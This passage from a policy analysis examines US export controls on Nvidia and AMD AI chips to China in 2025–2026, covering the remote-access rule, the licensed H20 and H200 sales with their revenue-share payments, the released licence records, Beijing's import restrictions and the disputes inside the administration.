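BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, but the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier data centres as "contestable". Operators had good reason to think that renting to Chinese companies was legal, because BIS had twice told the industry so. If officials now treat some of those contracts as violations, companies may become reluctant to rely on BIS's advice. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

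China's Commerce Ministry said the measures undermined market rules and disrupted supply chains. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst quoted by Global Times, expects slower licensing to delay data centres in Southeast Asia and Latin America, including those for local customers. The concern is legitimate, and American companies made a similar complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule. The new licence requirement applies to far fewer friendly countries than that rule did, but those countries include some of the largest data-centre markets in Southeast Asia.

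John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

### The first effects on shipments

Companies reacted before the 90 days were up. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro reportedly cannot deliver even machines that buyers there had already ordered. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects.

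Part of this may be temporary, while companies work out how to apply for licences. It will also take time to affect Chinese developers. Chen thinks the H20 and H200 chips already in China could sustain current operations for six to 12 months, and expects companies to struggle more when they need bigger clusters to train their next flagship models. If the rule works as intended, its effects on Chinese models should therefore appear in the second half of 2027 or later.

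### The Remote Access Security Act

The new rule controls remote access indirectly, by requiring a licence for the chips that a data centre buys. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence for the access itself when a foreign user connects to a controlled chip over a network, even if the chip never crosses a border.

This would cover a gap that Nanos and colleagues point out. Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, and an export rule does not apply to chips that stay in the country. A law would also be harder to reverse than a rule and would settle the legal doubt that BIS's earlier advice created.

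The House passed the Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it had not become law by 4 December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among the legislation still to come. It is not among the three chip measures reported to be in the compromise defence bill, so it will probably need another route through the Senate.

### Failed controls, or unenforced ones?

Opponents of the controls see leakage as proof that they fail. If Chinese companies get Nvidia's chips anyway, they argue, the United States annoys its trading partners and burdens honest companies for little benefit. Sam Altman doubted chip controls partly for this reason. Huang also called the controls "a failure" in May 2025, but he blamed Chinese competition, since he was denying that chips were being diverted.

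Large-scale diversion weakens part of Huang's case. Chinese buyers who pay smugglers for Nvidia's chips have not been satisfied with Huawei's, and their developers are still using CUDA. Nvidia also earns money from the first sale of a diverted chip, so its real share of the Chinese market was probably above the zero that Huang announced in October 2025.

Supporters of the controls reply that the government never properly enforced them. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer to cover Southeast Asia and Australia. It left remote access legal for four years after the first chip controls, and it took 17 months to list Megaspeed. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double America's advantage in compute, which implies that Chinese firms would lose about half the compute they could otherwise use.

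Supporters of the controls still have to show that better enforcement is possible. Tighter controls make chips scarcer in China, which raises the price smugglers can charge. A trader whose company is blacklisted can also set up a new one in days. Remote access should be easier to police, because a large data centre is a visible building that needs a power supply and regular deliveries of new chips.

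Both sides also tend to treat leakage as all or nothing. If the SemiAnalysis figure is right, the diverted chips have about 5% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia is making in 2026 alone. That is a lot for Chinese developers who are short of chips, but probably much less than they would have bought in an open market.

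## What happened when the United States allowed some sales?

Some of the Nvidia chips that entered China in 2026 did so legally. Jensen Huang had said the controls closed the Chinese market to Nvidia, but the Trump administration had reopened it twice, for the H20 in the summer of 2025 and for the much faster H200 that December. If Chinese companies turn to Huawei only because Washington stops them from buying Nvidia's chips, they should have returned to Nvidia once Washington allowed sales. The largest companies tried to, but the Chinese government let in very few of the chips.

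### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, which stopped Nvidia's sales of the chip there. Huang lobbied for a reversal, and in July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. BIS issued the first licences in August, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down.

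At the end of that month, Nvidia told investors it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s over the next three months if geopolitical problems eased. It sold about $50 million worth, and the government's 15% share of that would be $7.5 million. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, blamed the shortfall on geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. This was a far larger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 has nearly seven times its total processing performance (TPP). The decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

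BIS turned the decision into a rule in January 2026. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, at 15,824 and 4,800. AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, is closer to them, at about 20,900 and 6,000, so BIS probably set the limits with that chip in mind.

The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. It can send China at most half as many of a given chip as it sells to American customers. The buyer has to screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export. The supply conditions resemble the GAIN AI Act, which Huang had lobbied against weeks earlier. In PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), a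 BIS spokesperson describes the conditions as "significant additional national security-related requirements". The laboratory can confirm a chip's speed, but BIS relies mostly on the buyer's assurances about how the chip is used in a Chinese data centre.

### Can the government charge for a licence?

There are two legal objections to the 15% payment. The first is that the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports because the government based it on the value of the cargo rather than on the services the exporter received, and the 15% payment is also based on value, as a percentage of the chip's price. The second is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application.

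The administration could reply that the companies agreed to pay. It could also argue that a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China is not exported from an American state. Nvidia told its investors in August 2025 that the government had not published a regulation setting out the payment. Opponents therefore had little to challenge.

For the H200, the administration used a 25% tariff. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the government can collect the tariff when they arrive. This version has firmer legal support, because the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president put tariffs on imports that threaten national security. But the tariff exempts chips bound for American data centres, so it falls mainly on chips that will soon be re-exported, and critics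 can argue that it is in effect an export tax. Bringing the chips into the country also weakens the argument that they aren't exports from an American state.

Nvidia and AMD have the clearest right to sue, but neither has much reason to challenge an arrangement that lets it sell to China. The payments also don't address the security objection. If an H200 is dangerous in the hands of a Chinese developer, giving the US Treasury a quarter of the price doesn't make it less dangerous.

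### "Approved, not shipped"

The government normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish those for the H200 and MI325X chips, under a provision that allows disclosure in the national interest. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million of these chips. BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026.

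PBS News reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The US Defense Department lists all four as having ties to the Chinese military. Together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, who used to work for the US government, called this share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But the Defense Department added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences.

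Every application listed the risk of diversion as "low". Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called fake companies and suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times reported that both had empty offices. Neither firm replied to CNBC's questions, and Mast did not say that BIS had approved sales through the firms. Mast also sponsors the AI OVERWATCH Act, so he had a reason to publicise the most embarrassing parts of the records.

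Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, drew the opposite conclusion, that officials who approve one chip in four are not approving everything "willy nilly". The approval rate is weak evidence for either view because a company that expects BIS to cut its request can ask for more.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records are marked "Approved, not shipped". They describe the situation on 11 May, so they can't show how many chips arrived later.

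In mid-July, an American trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity of Nvidia's H200 chips had shipped to China. ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In late August, Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China.

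Nvidia did better than that, selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in China in the three months to 25 October. At about $30,000 per chip, that is roughly 80,000 H200s, or 9% of the number BIS had approved for both companies. The actual number could differ somewhat because prices vary and the $2.4 billion may include other Hopper products. If the tariff applied to the whole amount, the government collected about $600 million.

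On 17 November Kress, who was interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

### How much compute was at stake?

An H200 counts as one H100 equivalent and an AMD MI325X as about 1.3. Counting every approved chip as one H100 equivalent gives a total of 880,000, which is a slight underestimate.

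For comparison, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. That would power 1.5 million H100s, in servers that draw about 10 kilowatts for eight chips. If OpenAI had used only Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell systems, which draw 145 kilowatts and whose chips are each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, it would have had the equivalent of 2.4 million H100s. The real figure is probably between the two.

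| H200 and MI325X chips for China | Number | Share of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requested | 3.4 million | 140% to 220% |
| Approved | 880,000 | 37% to 58% |
| Sold by Nvidia (estimate) | 80,000 | 3% to 5% |

The approved chips would have given Chinese companies roughly half as much compute as OpenAI had, or about as much as all the Ascend chips Huawei is making in 2026. The chips Nvidia actually sold added little to China's total compute. They could still matter to a single developer, since 10,000 H200s are about five times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, and each has much faster links to other chips than DeepSeek's H800s had.

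### What Beijing did

Chinese officials began discouraging purchases almost as soon as Washington allowed them. The internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20's suspected tracking features in July 2025, and in August officials urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders were insulted by remarks the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had made on television in July. He said that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chips, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

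China then added more restrictions. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. In October customs officers stepped up checks for Nvidia chips at major ports, and in November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips.

Beijing treated the H200 less consistently. In January 2026, customs officials told their agents that the chip was not permitted. Later that month, Reuters reported that the government had approved purchases of several hundred thousand by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, but no large deliveries followed. Each purchase needed approval from China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission.

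By the summer, the Chinese government had settled on a narrow exception. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) summarises a July report by The Information that companies could receive a limited number of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. The exception for training is consistent with DeepSeek's difficulty in training models on Huawei's chips.

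In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong. In early November about 600,000 H200s were there. They would need about 750 megawatts, and Tom's Hardware notes that Hong Kong can't supply enough power for them. Nvidia can't have booked most of these chips as sales, since all 600,000 would have brought in $18 billion at $30,000 each.

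### Did the buyers come back?

Huang told Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Nvidia also argued in the debate over the H200 that China would build its own alternatives if the ban remained. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026) reports both that argument and Amodei's reply that Chinese chief executives themselves said the embargo was holding them back. Amodei expected the sales to remove that obstacle. Other critics thought Beijing would favour Chinese chips whatever Washington did.

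The critics' prediction about Beijing has held up best so far. David Sacks, who had supported the sales, conceded within days of the H200 announcement that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. Amodei's warning remains largely untested, because too few chips arrived to show how a large supply would affect Chinese models.

Chinese companies did want to buy Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card that Nvidia can sell in China without breaching the controls. The orders were worth over $35 billion at list price, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*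 (2026).

Those orders overstate demand. Nvidia told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested, which gives every buyer a reason to order more than it needs. At that rate, the three companies would get 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Still, their attitude had changed. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026) reports that Chinese companies avoided the RTX 6000D, a similar chip, in 2025 because they thought it too expensive for its performance. The RTX 6000D's price in China doubled after Nvidia stopped making it.

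Huawei's orders did not fall. In September Eric Xu still said that Huawei could sell every Ascend chip it made. This shows that permission from Washington was not enough to take business away from Huawei. Huang may still be right that American chips take sales from Huawei, because 80,000 H200s are too few to satisfy customers who were already short of chips.

### Was it too late?

The Chinese government stopped companies from buying Nvidia's chips, so the low number of deliveries mostly reflects Chinese policy and is weak evidence against lock-in, the idea that computing platforms keep their users. Prices are a better guide to what the companies wanted. The price of an H200 server tripled, while reports in April put the rise in Huawei's prices at around 20%. A general shortage would raise the price of any AI chip, so the difference suggests that Chinese developers probably still preferred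 Nvidia by a wide margin. The comparison is rough, because unofficial sellers also charge for the risk they take.

That supports Huang's claim that users don't leave a platform easily, but it gives less support to his policy, because Chinese developers' reliance on Nvidia's platform is worth little to the company if their government won't let them buy its chips. Lutnick's hope of getting them "addicted" gave Beijing a reason to intervene before they became more dependent.

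Huang could answer that the permission came too late to repair the damage done by the ban. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, before the H20 ban, Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China. Chinese officials were already encouraging companies to buy domestic chips, but they had not blocked Nvidia's. They became much stricter after Washington banned the H20 and then allowed its sale again for a fee, which showed that American supply could stop at any time.

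The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits another. Huawei was making far more chips by late 2025 than it had been two years earlier, so Beijing was able to turn Nvidia away. The exception for training suggests that Beijing admits roughly as many foreign chips as it thinks China still needs. If so, unrestricted sales in 2023 and 2024 would only have delayed Beijing's turn away from Nvidia. Licensed sales would also give each American camp the result it least wants, because China would get Nvidia's chips for training its strongest models, where they are hardest to replace, and Huawei would keep the growing market for chips to run those models.

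Nvidia has managed without most of that business so far. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, about twice as much as a year earlier, and the licensed Chinese sales made up 2% of it. All its customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5%, or $11 billion, which would include products that need no licence, such as gaming cards.

### Bessent against Lutnick

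The Megaspeed investigation made a dispute within the administration public. On 13 November, the day after Huang resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that he was frustrated with the Commerce Department. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) called it an unusually public rebuke. Bessent said that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that Commerce "has the pen".

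Lutnick runs the Commerce Department and was reportedly close to Huang. The New York Times reported that he had resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's more advanced chips. Three days after Bessent's interview, BIS issued the remote access rule and credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. This suggests that Lutnick had lost control of at least that decision. BIS also says that several agencies take part in licensing decisions, so he may not be solely responsible for the H200 approvals.

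Bessent is not asking for an end to licensed sales. On 20 November, the day after the committee released its records, he said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. A week earlier he had said that Trump wanted China to get nothing "above H100s". The H200 exceeds the H100 in memory but matches it in processing speed, so the two statements are consistent only if Bessent was thinking of speed. He disagrees with Lutnick mainly about Chinese access to chips through companies like Megaspeed.

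As of early December 2026, BIS still reviews applications to sell the H200 to China case by case, but Nvidia has announced no plan to resume shipments. Harvey Jones, who became the company's first chair in November, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Huang has since returned as chief executive and still wants to compete in China. If the defence bill becomes law with the AI OVERWATCH Act in it, Congress will also be able to review further licences. Beijing will still have to decide whether to let the chips in.
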